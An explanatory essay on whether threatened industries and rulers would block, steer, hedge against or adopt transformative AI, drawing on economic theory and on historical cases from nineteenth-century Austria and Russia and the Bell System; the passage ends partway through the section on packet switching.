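# Whether powerful industries would let transformative AI undermine them or would steer its development

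## What an incumbent stands to lose, and its four responses

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That would take away the profits of many established industries, some of which have enough money and political influence to resist. They could accept the loss, try to stop the technology, or steer its development to suit their existing business. Economists have studied this choice for more than sixty years, mostly for much smaller inventions, and their theories are a reasonable starting point for judging how an industry might treat AI.

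The term "transformative AI" comes from philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used it for AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The essay also gives more concrete tests. AI would qualify if it could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers. It would also qualify if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing some other technology, and that technology then drove the transition. Because readers often take the term to mean something smaller, Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. On that chart, the change that followed the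 Industrial Revolution is far larger than the effect of the Black Death or the two world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is still far from obvious what a change "comparable" to the Industrial Revolution would consist of. The objection is fair, but an industry could lose its profits to AI well before anyone settled what counts as comparable.

An incumbent, such as an oil company, is a firm, industry or ruling group that profits from the present way of doing things. Karnofsky listed extremely cheap, clean energy among the developments that could remake the world, and thought that unexpectedly strong progress in AI could speed up almost any of them. Suppose an AI system finds a way to make clean electricity for a small fraction of today's cost. Most of the world would gain from the discovery. But an oil company's wells, refineries and pipelines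 keep their value only as long as people buy fuel, so its shareholders could lose most of their investment.

### Four responses

A company in that position has four ways to respond, and it can pursue several of them at once.

- It can block the technology, which means preventing or delaying it by law, by shelving it, or by denying it access to customers or inputs. The oil company might buy the patents and leave them unused, or lobby for a rule that keeps the new plants off the grid.
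- It can steer the technology by changing its form or direction so that it serves the existing business. The company might pay AI researchers to work on cheaper drilling, or on a clean fuel that still needs pipelines.
- It can hedge by buying a share in the threatening technology while keeping the old business.
- It can choose self-replacement and introduce the technology that destroys its own old product. The company would build the clean plants itself and let its oil sales fall.

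A company that does none of these takes the loss. Few boards would knowingly choose that, but a company can end up there if it misjudges the threat or notices it too late.

### The replacement effect

An incumbent's most profitable response depends first on whether anyone else could bring the new technology to market. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) worked out the case in which nobody else can. Suppose an invention lowers the cost of making a product, raising a monopolist's profit from P with the old method to P′ with the new one. The monopolist gains only the difference, P′ − P, because the new profit replaces the old.

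An outsider with the same invention could license it to an industry of many competing firms. If the invention cuts costs deeply enough, the outsider can set a royalty that brings the price to the monopoly level and so collect all of P′, which exceeds the monopolist's gain by P, the old profit. If the invention cuts costs less, the old method still competes, so the royalty per unit cannot exceed the saving per unit. The monopolist still gains less than the outsider, because it sells fewer units than a competitive industry and so saves on fewer of them.

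An unthreatened incumbent gains less from an innovation than an outsider would, which economists call the replacement effect. When a firm's new product takes sales from its old ones, this is called cannibalisation. An incumbent ruling group may fear losing power as well as income, which Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call the political replacement effect.

In Arrow's model, an incumbent that expected to own a technology as large as AI, and to profit enormously from it, would have little reason to hold back. The gap between the outsider's reward and the monopolist's never exceeds the old profit, P, so it shrinks in relative terms as inventions get bigger. If the old profit is 100 and the new one 130, the outsider's reward is more than four times the monopolist's (130 against 30). If the new profit is 1,000, the outsider's reward is only about a tenth larger (1,000 against 900). But a technology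 can be worth a great deal to the public and rather little to its seller. Very cheap energy might be like that, since buyers would get much of the benefit through lower prices.

The other qualification concerns new products rather than cheaper ways of making old ones. *Product Innovation Incentives* gives a model in which Arrow's ranking can reverse. In the model, a monopolist would sell both the old product and the new one, while a newcomer would have to compete with the seller of the old one. The monopolist has more to gain than the newcomer if the new product is better.

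### Preemption and buyouts

Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent, and treated a monopoly that newcomers could invade as closer to competition. Most incumbents face some danger of entry, which can reverse their calculation. The figures below are invented for illustration, and each is a total over the life of the product.

An incumbent earns 100 from its old product. It would earn 130 from the new product if it were the only seller. If a rival launches the new product instead, the incumbent's profit falls to 40 and the rival earns 50. Launching the new product would cost either firm 40.

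| Situation | What each choice leaves the incumbent | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| No rival exists | Keep the old product: 100. Launch: 130 − 40 = 90 | Keep the old product |
| A rival will launch unless the incumbent does so first, and will not sell out | Wait: 40. Launch first: 130 − 40 = 90 | Launch first |
| A single rival already holds the new product and is willing to sell | Refuse to buy: 40. Buy and shelve: 100 minus the price. Buy and launch: 90 minus the price | Buy and shelve, at a price between 10 and 60 |
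| Ten possible rivals, each asking 10 | Buy all ten and shelve: 0. Buy none: 40 | Buy none |

With no rival, the incumbent would spend 40 to gain 30, so it would not launch the new product. An outsider would launch the same product, because it has no old profit to lose and would make a net profit of 10 even while sharing the market.

Because of that outsider, the incumbent can no longer keep its 100. It must choose between 90 and 40, so it launches first. Developing or buying an innovation early so that a rival cannot use it is called preemption, and Richard Gilbert and David Newbery set out its logic in 1982. One seller usually earns more than two competing sellers do together, so the incumbent has more to protect than the rival has to win. In the example, being first is worth 90 to the incumbent (130 against 40) and only 50 to the rival. Preemption does not always bring the product to market.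 Norbäck, Olofsson and Persson (2020) recount that Gilbert and Newbery showed an incumbent may develop a "sleeping patent", which it never uses and holds only to keep others out. If a patent costing less than 10 were enough to stop the rival, the incumbent in the example would do better to patent the product and shelve it than to launch.

A buyout has a less welcome result, because the incumbent shelves the product. The rival would make 10 by launching (50 − 40), so it will accept any price above that. The incumbent would lose 60 if the rival launched, so it will pay up to 60. Once it owns the product, it again faces no rival and would gain nothing by launching. Economists call a purchase made to end a rival's project a killer acquisition. The range of 10 to 60 assumes that the incumbent can no longer launch first. If it could, it would be able to secure 90 on its own and would pay no more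 than 10 for the rival.

In the same example, an incumbent that hedged by buying a fifth of the rival's shares would receive 10 of the rival's 50, which would offset part of its own fall from 100 to 40. Steering would make the fall itself smaller. If the incumbent could influence the new product's design so that a rival's launch left it with 80 instead of 40, it would pay up to 40 for that influence.

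Economists have disputed how far preemption holds outside the simplest model. Gilbert and Newbery assume that invention is certain and that whoever spends more gets the patent. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, made invention uncertain and got the opposite result, with the incumbent investing less than its challenger and winning the patent less often than not. Wu (2011), in *Innovation Incentives and Competition in the Hard Disk Drive Industry*, explains that research spending then affects when the invention arrives. A challenger gains the whole profit from an earlier date, while an incumbent gains only the difference between that profit and the old profit it would still be earning. When the invention is radical, this replacement effect can outweigh the incumbent's advantage. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting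 and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that Gilbert and Newbery also assume nobody can resell a patent. If owners can sell, the more efficient inventor always wins the race and preemptive patenting never happens. One firm still ends up with the market, but the newcomer may as easily buy the incumbent's patent as the incumbent buy the newcomer's.

Buyouts also encourage the entry they are meant to stop. Rasmusen (1988), in *Entry for Buyout*, showed that the prospect of a buyout can make otherwise unprofitable entry profitable. In the example, a rival facing a cost of 55 would lose 5 by entering the market. If it spends the 55 anyway, it can credibly threaten to compete, and the incumbent would pay up to 60 to prevent that. Some economists defend the purchase of start-ups because the hope of a sale gives inventors a reason to invent, even if the buyer shelves the result. Letina, Schmutzler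 and Seibel (2024), in *Killer Acquisitions and Beyond*, regard that defence as incomplete.

Rasmusen also found that the presence of several potential entrants can discourage entry for buyout, and the last row of the table suggests why. Buying out nine of the ten rivals achieves nothing if the tenth goes ahead, and buying out all ten at 10 each would cost 100, which is more than the 60 in profit at stake.

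How many rivals an incumbent faces depends on how hard the invention is. If a new energy source takes thirty years and a national laboratory, there may be one rival or none. If AI systems can do most of the research, there may be dozens, and buying and shelving stops working. The incumbent in the example would also launch without a rival if the launch cost fell below 30, because the extra 30 of profit would then cover it. AI might reduce that cost much less for energy than for software, since somebody still has to build the plants.

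### Why a few firms can outweigh the public

An incumbent has to buy out each new rival separately, but a law that keeps the new product off the market costs about the same to obtain whether it stops one rival or ten. So as invention gets cheaper, an incumbent that wants to block a new product has more reason to switch from patenting to lobbying.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a handful of firms can prevail there over a public that outnumbers them by millions. A favourable law benefits every member of a group, including those who did nothing to obtain it, so each member would like the others to pay. Let V be the gain to the whole group, F the fraction of it that goes to one member, and C the cost of getting the law. That member has reason to pay for the entire campaign alone if F × V is greater than C.

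In an invented example, two equal oil companies stand to protect a combined 60, and a campaign costs 10. Each would keep 30, so either would pay for the campaign even if the other contributed nothing. A million households stand to gain 600 from cheap energy, ten times as much, but each household's share is 0.0006, so none would pay 10 to defend it. Olson (2008) points out in *Collective Action*, a dictionary entry on the theory, that no major country has a consumer organisation to which most consumers belong.

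Large groups sometimes organise, but Olson argued that they need either compulsion or a separate benefit that only members receive. American farmers joined the Farm Bureau in its early years partly because members got priority for technical help from government agricultural agents. Established groups find such means more easily than newcomers do, and would-be entrants to a protected industry almost never have them. Ostrom notes that the argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis", which fits Olson's claim about large groups but overstates his claim about small ones. Small groups do act, though they usually spend less than would be best for the group, and the largest member bears more than its share of the cost.

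Olson did not think that business always wins. A single industry is strong on questions that concern it alone, such as a tariff or a tax loophole, because it is normally the only organised group involved. Business as a whole is a large group with the usual weaknesses of large groups, and Olson judged its general lobbies no stronger than those of organised labour or farmers. The oil company's success would depend largely on who else organised. Households might not, but a few large manufacturers with heavy power bills, or the developers of the AI system, would be a small group with a great deal at stake, and Olson's reasoning applies equally to them.

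An April 2026 Econlib essay applies Olson directly to AI through the example of German tax advisers, whose income depends on a tax code too complicated for most people to handle alone. AI that could handle it cheaply would remove the need for them. The essay predicts that they will lobby for a rule that makes an AI-prepared tax return invalid until a certified human has reviewed and stamped it, and that they will justify the rule on grounds of data privacy or liability. Such a rule lies between blocking and steering, since the AI does the work and the adviser still collects a fee. The essay also notes that the advisers' fees fund their lobbying, so the lobby would run out of money if AI took the fees before the rule passed. An incumbent that wants legal protection therefore has good reason to seek it early.

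### Firms that fail by serving their best customers

This reasoning depends on the incumbent seeing the threat and working out how to respond. Harvard Business School professor Clayton Christensen argued in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) that well-run firms often lose their markets without making any obvious mistake.

In Christensen's account of disruptive innovation, a new technology usually starts out worse than the old one by the standards of the incumbent's best customers. Those customers bring in most of the profit and want a better version of what they already buy, so the firm puts its money and best people there. The early market for the new technology is small and pays poorly. It is hard to justify for a large company that needs large new sales every year, but it is big enough to sustain a start-up. The start-up sells to customers the incumbent does not much want and improves the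 product, slowly at first and then rapidly. By the time the product is good enough for the incumbent's own customers, the start-up is improving it too fast for the incumbent to catch up.

This explanation differs from the replacement effect in the motive it implies. Arrow's monopolist understands the new technology and declines it because the old profit is worth more, while Christensen's manager declines it because no one the firm listens to is asking for it. A monopolist protecting its profit will adopt the technology when a rival threatens that profit. For a firm that listens too closely to its customers, Christensen recommended a small separate unit with its own customers and targets modest enough for a small market to meet. In American retailing, the variety-store chain S. S. Kresge turned itself into the discounter Kmart, a clear case of self-replacement. F. W. Woolworth also opened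 a discount chain, Woolco, which failed. Christensen blamed Woolworth for running Woolco, which needed low margins and high volume, too closely with its existing high-margin business.

Disagreement within the company can have a similar effect. *Internal Disagreement and Disruptive Technologies* models a firm with two divisions, one of which loses from a new technology while the other gains. If the firm adopts the technology, the losing division works less well out of resentment, and if the firm refuses, the other division does the same. When the two divisions can do equal damage, the disagreement doesn't change the decision. When the division that gains can do more, the firm may even adopt too eagerly. IBM set the standard for personal computers but eventually left that business because it conflicted with selling large machines to corporations through a sales force. Encyclopaedia Britannica,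 by contrast, moved early and in 1995 became the first encyclopaedia on the World Wide Web, but its own sales staff were the obstacle.

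## Austria and Russia: rulers who resisted railways and factories

The usual examples of the political replacement effect are Austria and Russia in the first half of the nineteenth century. Absolute monarchs governed both countries with the support of landed nobles, and both fell behind as their neighbours industrialised. *The Political Economy of Industrialization* (Shchukin, 2026) reprints the economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimates of industrialisation per head, on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100. In 1830 Austria-Hungary was at 8, Russia at 7 and Germany at 9. By 1913 Germany had reached 85, Austria-Hungary 32 and Russia 20.

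In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that Austria and Russia industrialized slowly in large part because their monarchs and nobles held industry back, fearing they would lose their position if it grew. The two governments' actions support part of that account.

### Francis I and the Austrian reforms of 1848

The French Revolution influenced the whole reign of Francis I, who ruled Austria from 1792 to 1835. In the 1790s senior officials came to believe that factories would create a class of industrial workers who would spread revolutionary ideas. With the emperor's sympathy, they opposed large enterprises and tried to keep the population on the land. According to the historian Jerome Blum, Francis refused plans for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country".

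The engineer Franz Anton von Gerstner began a horse-drawn railway between Linz and Budweis while Francis was still on the throne, so only steam railways had to wait for his death. In December 1841 the government decreed that the state would pay for four trunk railways. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore go too far when they write that Austria had to wait for Francis's death to get its first railway and that the government kept to his policies until 1848.

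The restrictions on knowledge lasted longer. Cvrcek points out in *Was the Industrial Revolution censored in Austria before 1848?* that Austria had a modern civil code from 1812 and a fairly honest administration. But censors vetted publications before they appeared, secondary schools taught a classical curriculum, officials discouraged new technical schools, and even a scientific society needed the state's permission.

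Revolution broke out in March 1848. The army had defeated it by the summer of 1849, and by the end of 1851 the new emperor, Franz Joseph, had restored near-absolute rule. But he could not undo all the changes of the revolutionary years. Peasants' forced labour for landlords had ended in 1848, and the customs border with Hungary had ended in 1850. There were also more technical schools, and censors interfered much less with non-political journals.

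Acemoglu and Robinson treat 1848 as the moment when Austria's rulers stopped resisting industry, but economic activity did not change suddenly. Cvrcek tested 259 statistical series covering 1815 to 1875 and found that economic activity kept to its earlier trends through 1848–51, while technical education, periodicals and learned societies turned sharply upward. Surveys of steam engines in Bohemia between 1841 and 1863 suggest that this new openness was linked to industrial growth, since the districts that gained most from it went on to add engines fastest. If Cvrcek is right, Austria's rulers did more harm by restricting what people could learn than by refusing railways.

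### Nicholas I and his ministers

In Russia the resistance came mainly from the ministers. The transport ministry rejected a first set of railway proposals in 1826, saying that railways would lose money and be hard to run in winter (Levin 2021, *The First Main Line in Russia*). Gerstner arrived in 1834 and proposed a network linking St Petersburg, Moscow, the Volga and a southern port. His terms included a twenty-year monopoly on building railways throughout the empire, free state land and permanent ownership of the lines.

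The finance minister, Count Kankrin, was among the strongest critics of railways. He called even a single line from St Petersburg to Kazan "several centuries premature". He argued that locomotives would consume the forests, because Russia lacked coal, and that the army would need a huge stock of wagons that would stand idle in peacetime. He also expected unrest among peasants who earned money by carting goods, according to *Polemics of the 1830-1840s on Railway Transport Role* (Kolpakov, 2021). Recent wars had pushed up the state's debts, so his objections were partly about money as well as public order. Owners of canals and stagecoaches opposed railways because they would lose business.

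Tsar Nicholas I disagreed with his ministers. In 1835 he wrote on Gerstner's proposal that he was convinced of its usefulness. The government refused the monopoly but allowed a short line from St Petersburg to the palace town of Tsarskoe Selo, which opened in 1837. Nicholas then approved a line from Warsaw to the Austrian border for military reasons. It opened in 1848 and, according to RailStaff, a railway trade publication, was first used to carry troops to crush an uprising in Hungary. For the longer route from St Petersburg to Moscow, the government sent two engineers to study American railways for a year. They reported in favour, but the Committee of Ministers still voted heavily against the line. Nicholas overruled the committee early in 1842 and ordered construction at public expense, to keep the line in government hands. It opened in 1851.

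Russia built three railways during Nicholas's reign, from 1825 to 1855, although Acemoglu and Robinson say it built only one. Kolpakov puts the total at 980 versts (about 1,050 kilometres), or some 1.5 per cent of the world's track, which was still tiny for so large a country. But Nicholas did more to steer railways than to block them, since he refused a private monopoly, kept the main line under state control and used the Warsaw line to move soldiers. Officials did not stop factories altogether either, and by 1861 mechanised factories made about 90 per cent of Russia's cotton yarn and 85 per cent of its sugar.

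Russia's defeat in the Crimean War of 1853–56 changed the policy. Nicholas's successor, Alexander II, concluded that technical inferiority had left Russia exposed. He began building railways on a large scale, introduced a Western legal system and freed the serfs. The earlier fears had some basis, since industrialisation created an urban working class that went on strike in 1902–03 and helped bring about the revolution of 1905.

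### Why a half-secure ruler blocks

Acemoglu and Robinson built a model to explain why some rulers accept new technology and others refuse it. The ruler's income comes from taxing citizens' output, and the ruler can adopt, at no cost, a technology that multiplies that output by α. The citizens then decide whether to replace the ruler.

The model expresses the cost of replacing a ruler as a share of output. For a ruler who has kept the technology out, the cost averages γ × μ (gamma times mu). Adopting the technology lowers the average to μ because it upsets the arrangements that protected the ruler. A high μ therefore means a secure ruler, and a high γ means a technology that destroys much of that security. The actual cost is equally likely to fall anywhere within half a unit of the average, and it can be negative if the newcomer would govern better.

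Citizens will replace a ruler who has adopted the technology only when the cost of replacing the ruler is negative, so that ruler survives with probability ½ + μ. If the ruler has blocked the technology, citizens will bear a cost of up to α − 1, the share by which output would rise, because a new ruler always adopts it. The blocking ruler survives with probability ½ + γμ − (α − 1). Both probabilities are limited to the range from 0 to 1.

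A ruler who adopts and survives has α times as much to tax, so the ruler blocks only if

α × (½ + μ) < ½ + γμ − (α − 1).

Suppose the technology raises output by a tenth, so α is 1.1. The table gives both sides of the condition for three levels of security and two values of γ.

| Security (μ) | Chance of survival after adopting | Value of adopting (chance × 1.1) | Value of blocking if γ = 1.5 | Value of blocking if γ = 2 |
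|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When γ is 1.5, the ruler adopts in all three cases, and would block only if μ were between about 0.375 and 0.41. When γ is 2, the technology does more damage to the ruler's position, and the range of μ in which the ruler blocks widens to between about 0.17 and 0.41. The ruler with a μ of 0.3 therefore blocks.

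The insecure ruler, at 0.1, has little protection to lose and would anger citizens by withholding the technology. At 0.6, the ruler is safe with or without the technology and collects more tax by allowing it. The Gulf monarchies now investing in AI may be in a similar position. Only a ruler in between has an advantage that is worth keeping and that the technology could destroy.

Larger gains make blocking less attractive, much as the replacement effect in firms shrinks when the new profit is large. If a technology at least doubled output, no ruler in this model would block it, because even a ruler with no advantage (μ = 0) would have an even chance of keeping twice the revenue, which is worth as much as keeping the current revenue for certain. This result might not extend to transformative AI, because it assumes that citizens would not, on average, gain by replacing a ruler who adopts. If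 AI left citizens better off without their present rulers, those rulers' chance of survival could fall towards zero, and a share of the larger output would be worth little to them.

Acemoglu and Robinson also consider income that comes with power but does not grow with technology, such as feudal dues. This income makes power more valuable without increasing the reward for innovation, so rulers are more likely to block new technology. They think this helps explain the resistance in Austria and Russia, where nobles drew large incomes from peasant labour and owned land that a new regime could easily seize. An educated workforce makes blocking less likely, because it raises the gain from new technology.

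### Losing power and losing income

The political replacement effect differs from the older idea that interest groups resist whatever reduces their income. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that loss of income is not decisive for a group that keeps power, because it can use that power to take a share of the gains. A group that expects to lose power cannot count on a share, because nobody could make its successors pay any compensation they promised.

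Britain is the main example of a country whose elite did not resist industrialisation. Landowners controlled Parliament when it began and let it proceed, although it reduced the value of their land. The House of Lords protected their interests, and they gave up power gradually, through extensions of the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Many landowners also had money in trade.

In Prussia, the largest German state, the landowning nobles known as Junkers opposed factories in the east before 1848. After that year's revolutions, they moved towards an alliance with industrialists. The constitution of the later German Empire gave Prussia 17 of the 58 votes in the upper chamber, enough in practice to stop laws they disliked. When industrialisation threatened their rents, the Junkers obtained tariffs on farm goods.

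An oil company cannot tax the technology that replaces its product, so for most firms the main concern is still lost income. A company with enough influence to secure a subsidy or a compulsory fee is closer to the Junkers' position, and might accept a technology it would otherwise fight.

Shchukin suggests that landowning rulers also built railways to make industrialists loyal. In Shchukin's model, an industrialist can try to overthrow the landowners and take office, but a successful revolt may instead bring workers to power, and they would seize all private capital. If office is worth 30 to the industrialist and the workers would win one time in four, the industrialist has reason to revolt only while the income from capital is below 90, because a one-in-four risk of losing 90 offsets a three-in-four chance of gaining 30. The landowners can remove that reason by building railways that raise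 the income above 90. They will do so if staying in office is worth more to them than the cost of construction and the loss of some land rent. The model has not been tested statistically, but it would explain why some rulers actively promoted industry, when a secure ruler would only have needed to tolerate it.

### Foreign threats

Japan's rulers changed course under outside pressure. The Tokugawa shoguns had almost prohibited overseas trade, partly to keep rival lords from growing stronger, according to Acemoglu and Robinson. Then Britain defeated China in 1842, and an American fleet entered Tokyo Bay in 1853. A new government took power in 1868 and pursued rapid industrialisation while tightening its control. It stripped the great lords of their powers and left much of industry to a few wealthy families that worked closely with the state. In 1913 Japan was still only level with Russia on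 Bairoch's measure of industrialisation, with both at 20, though Japan had started later.

Acemoglu and Robinson add such a threat to their model by supposing that a stronger country may invade and remove the ruler. Higher output makes a successful invasion less likely, which gives the ruler a second reason to adopt the technology. In the example, adopting makes the ruler's chance of escaping conquest 1.1 times as high, as long as neither choice makes the country completely safe. This raises the value of adopting by another tenth. With γ at 2, the range in which the ruler blocks shrinks from 0.17–0.41 to about 0.26–0.33, and with γ at 1.5 it disappears. A ruler at 0.3 facing the more disruptive technology would still block, but only narrowly (0.97 against 1.00).

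Competition between states over AI could work in the same way. A government that worries about AI's effect on its rule, or faces demands for restrictions from a threatened industry, has a reason not to restrict AI if it expects a rival state to gain a military lead as a result. That reason would weaken if the rivals agreed on common limits, and it would hardly apply to uses of AI that have little to do with national strength.

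### How well the theory fits

University of Messina economists Leone Leonida, Dario Maimone Ansaldo Patti and Pietro Navarra tested the theory using data from 102 countries for 1980 to 2005. According to *Why Economic Backwardness Persists*, a Reason magazine article about the study, governments facing either very little or a great deal of political competition tended to liberalise their economies, while those facing a moderate amount tended not to. Corrupt governments liberalised less, and governments at higher risk of international violence liberalised more. Education made little difference, contrary to what the model implies.

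The result offers some support for the theory, but the test is indirect. The researchers used an index of economic freedom, covering taxes, regulation, trade and similar matters, rather than checking whether governments allowed particular technologies. They measured political competition on a scale from full autocracy to full democracy, which is only a rough guide to a ruler's security, because one autocrat may be safe for decades while another is about to fall.

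The historical cases have a related weakness. Acemoglu and Robinson have no independent measure of how secure a nineteenth-century ruler was, so they judge it from the history they want to explain. Ottoman sultans, for example, look secure yet often resisted reform. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the sultans were in fact vulnerable, citing Selim III, whose opponents deposed him in 1807 after he tried to modernise the army and the tax system. This is reasonable for Selim, but with enough reinterpretation of this sort almost any ruler could fit the theory.

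Germany only partly fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account. Wegner (2014) observes in *Defensive Modernization* that Prussia and Austria had similar political systems before 1848, with nobles in control and no constitution limiting the monarch, but took different economic paths. Prussia opened most trades to newcomers in 1810, and a customs union joined many of the German states in 1834. Austria kept high tariffs, and its monarchs gave economic development a low priority. Wegner attributes the difference to competition among the German states after Napoleon's invasions, which made a productive economy essential to a monarch's survival. Reforming officials then won the nobles' consent by protecting their estates. This explanation fits Acemoglu and Robinson's view of foreign threats, but not their claim that Germany could not turn towards industry until its landowners felt secure in the 1850s.

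Other critics object to how Acemoglu and Robinson choose and read their evidence. Kopsidis and Bromley dispute the account of German history in a related paper the two wrote with other colleagues. Reddy (2025), in *Why Nobelists Fail*, doubts that such a simple framework can adequately explain the facts. Arslanov (2016), in *Geography, institutions and the roots of global inequality*, finds a "systematic bias" in the cases in Acemoglu and Robinson's 2012 book, *Why Nations Fail*. One case is that of William Lee, an English clergyman who invented a knitting machine in 1589. Elizabeth I refused him a patent because the machine would take work from her subjects, which the book presents as a ruler blocking a technology. According to Arslanov, the book leaves out that Henry IV of France invited Lee to set up a workshop in Rouen, and that Lee's son later brought the business back to London, where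 it did well.

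## The Bell System's control of telephone technology

For most of the twentieth century the Bell System, a group of companies whose parent was the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), ran nearly the whole American telephone network. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) reports that in the early 1970s Bell's companies had more than 85 per cent of local telephone service, 85 per cent of long-distance service and 82 per cent of the market for telephone equipment, which its subsidiary Western Electric made. In 1974 the group employed about a million people, and its revenue equalled 1.7 per cent of American GDP, compared with 1.3 per cent for Apple in 2020.

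AT&T could not ban inventions, but it could shut out rivals by refusing to connect them to its local lines. Companies that made telephones or sold long-distance calls needed those lines to reach customers. Price regulation may have encouraged AT&T to refuse connections, because regulators held down the price of local service, which made profits in less regulated markets, such as equipment, more attractive. AT&T also owned Bell Laboratories, one of the most productive industrial laboratories in history, so some of the inventions that worried its managers came from its own staff.

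### Hickman's recorder

In 1934 Clarence Hickman, an engineer at Bell Labs, had a working answering machine that recorded messages on magnetic tape. The Danish inventor Valdemar Poulsen had demonstrated magnetic recording in Paris in 1900 with a machine that used wire. In a letter reproduced in *Clarence Hickman #2* (Brady, 1999), Hickman wrote that wire had to run at about six feet per second to record well, while thin tape gave much better results at about nine inches per second. For six months in 1934, people who called Bell Labs heard a recorded message and could leave their own, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold*.

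AT&T's management then ordered the laboratory to stop all research on magnetic recording and kept Hickman's work secret. Decades later, the historian Mark Clark found Hickman's notebook in the Bell archives, along with memoranda explaining the decision, and published the story in *Technology and Culture* in 1993. The law professor Tim Wu, in *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years*, quotes the central fear, that recording would "greatly restrict the use of the telephone". Managers expected businessmen to worry that a recorded conversation could undo a written contract, and other callers to stop discussing anything obscene or dubious. Wu reports in *Communications of the ACM* that, by an estimate Clark found, such calls made up about two-thirds of the total.

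AT&T feared that recorders would reduce the number of calls, but people went on using the telephone after recorders became common, so the fear was at least greatly exaggerated. Without competitors, AT&T had no need to test its forecast, whereas a rival would have had a reason to sell the machine and see what happened. Watzinger and Schnitzer consider the episode consistent with Arrow's replacement effect, but it is only a loose example, since AT&T was protecting the number of calls and nobody would have bought an answering machine instead of a telephone.

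AT&T responded to the demand for message-taking in a way that suited it. *AT&T's Response*, from Recording History, reports that from 1936 customers could forward calls to a distant switchboard, where the staff of a private answering service wrote down messages. The service was expensive, but it used conventional equipment leased from AT&T and left no recording. For some years AT&T and its regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), also forbade customers to use other firms' answering machines. AT&T began offering the technology to its customers 17 years after Hickman's trial.

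Tim Wu calls this sort of behaviour the Kronos effect, after the Titan in Greek myth who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. A dominant company tries to destroy new technologies while they are still weak, in case one later replaces it. AT&T had some reason for this fear, because the telephone had brought down Western Union, the telegraph company that was once the largest corporation in America. Bell Labs did invent technologies that might threaten the Bell System, although Wu argues that it could not. Hickman's machine came from Bell Labs, and so did one of the defining patents for the cellular telephone, filed in 1970, although Wu lists mobile telephones among the technologies that AT&T held back. AT&T's headquarters decided whether customers would get what the laboratory invented.

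### Hush-A-Phone and the Carterfone

AT&T also had to deal with outside inventions. Since 1911 its tariff, the prices and conditions it filed with its regulator, had prohibited customers from attaching anything the company had not supplied. Customers who disobeyed could lose their service. AT&T applied the rule even to a plastic cover on the telephone book in a public booth, according to History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit*. The engineer Paul Baran said in *An Interview with Paul Baran* (O'Neill, 1990) that a Bell company sued an undertaker who gave such covers away, arguing that the undertaker's advertising on them cost AT&T revenue.

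The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby could not overhear the caller. Its maker had sold it since 1921, and more than 125,000 had gone into use. The maker complained to the FCC in December 1948, after the telephone companies told dealers and users that the rule prohibited the device. The commissioners accepted that the cup did not physically harm the network, but they found that it could muffle the speaker's voice by up to 13 decibels. They ruled for AT&T in December 1955, four years after hearing the final arguments.

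In November 1956, the federal appeals court in Washington overturned that ruling in *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America*. The judges pointed out that a caller could produce the same muffled voice with a cupped hand, and that the muffling affected only the two people on the line. They held that customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". They also thought it unfair that AT&T could sell a device until the FCC stopped it, while a competitor needed the FCC's permission first.

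The FCC then told AT&T to allow the cup and any other harmless device. AT&T's revised tariff, which the FCC let take effect in 1957, still banned equipment that linked the telephone network to another system, even if it was harmless. The ban covered the Carterfone, which Thomas Carter of Dallas had sold since 1959 to firms that used two-way radios. An operator placed the telephone handset in a cradle on the device, which passed voices between the telephone line and the radio. By the end of 1966 Carter had sold about 3,500 of them, while the telephone companies warned customers not to use them.

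Carter sued under the antitrust laws, and the court sent the technical question to the FCC. A committee of the American Petroleum Institute and a research institute of the national retailers' association joined the case on Carter's side. Both belonged to industries that had organised long before the dispute, an advantage that Olson's theory of lobbying would predict. AT&T argued that it had to control every part of the network because it was responsible for the whole, and that outside manufacturers would resist any improvement that made their products obsolete. The FCC rejected both arguments in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (June 1968). It ruled that the ban had always been unlawful, though AT&T could set technical standards for outside equipment.

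According to the economic historian Peter Temin, the FCC readily accepted weak claims of harm in the 1940s and 1950s. By the 1960s, the FCC official Bernard Strassburg was running an inquiry into computers and communications, and he wanted AT&T to explain exactly how an outside device would damage its network. Opinion inside the company was changing too. H. I. Romnes, an engineer who became chairman in 1967, expected computers to bring AT&T new business.

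Even so, AT&T gave up control slowly. After the Carterfone decision, its tariff still required customers to get dialling equipment, including the ordinary telephone, from the telephone company, according to the FCC. In April 1973 AT&T's side published a study of 1,523 problems with customers' own equipment and blamed that equipment for worse service. Five weeks later the FCC reported that the data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the company's, according to History of Computer Communications.

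### The refusal of packet switching

Baran's own dispute with AT&T was over a new kind of communications network, meant to survive a nuclear attack. He designed it in the early 1960s at RAND, a research organisation that served mainly the US Air Force. The design split each message into small blocks of digital data. Each block carried its own address and took its own route through a mesh of switching points, and the receiving end put the blocks back in order. The internet uses this method, now called packet switching.

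RAND's simulations showed that a mesh with about three times the minimum number of links would keep working after an enemy had destroyed more than half of it. AT&T's network was analogue and hierarchical. A call lost quality at each link, and the company never sent one through more than five links.

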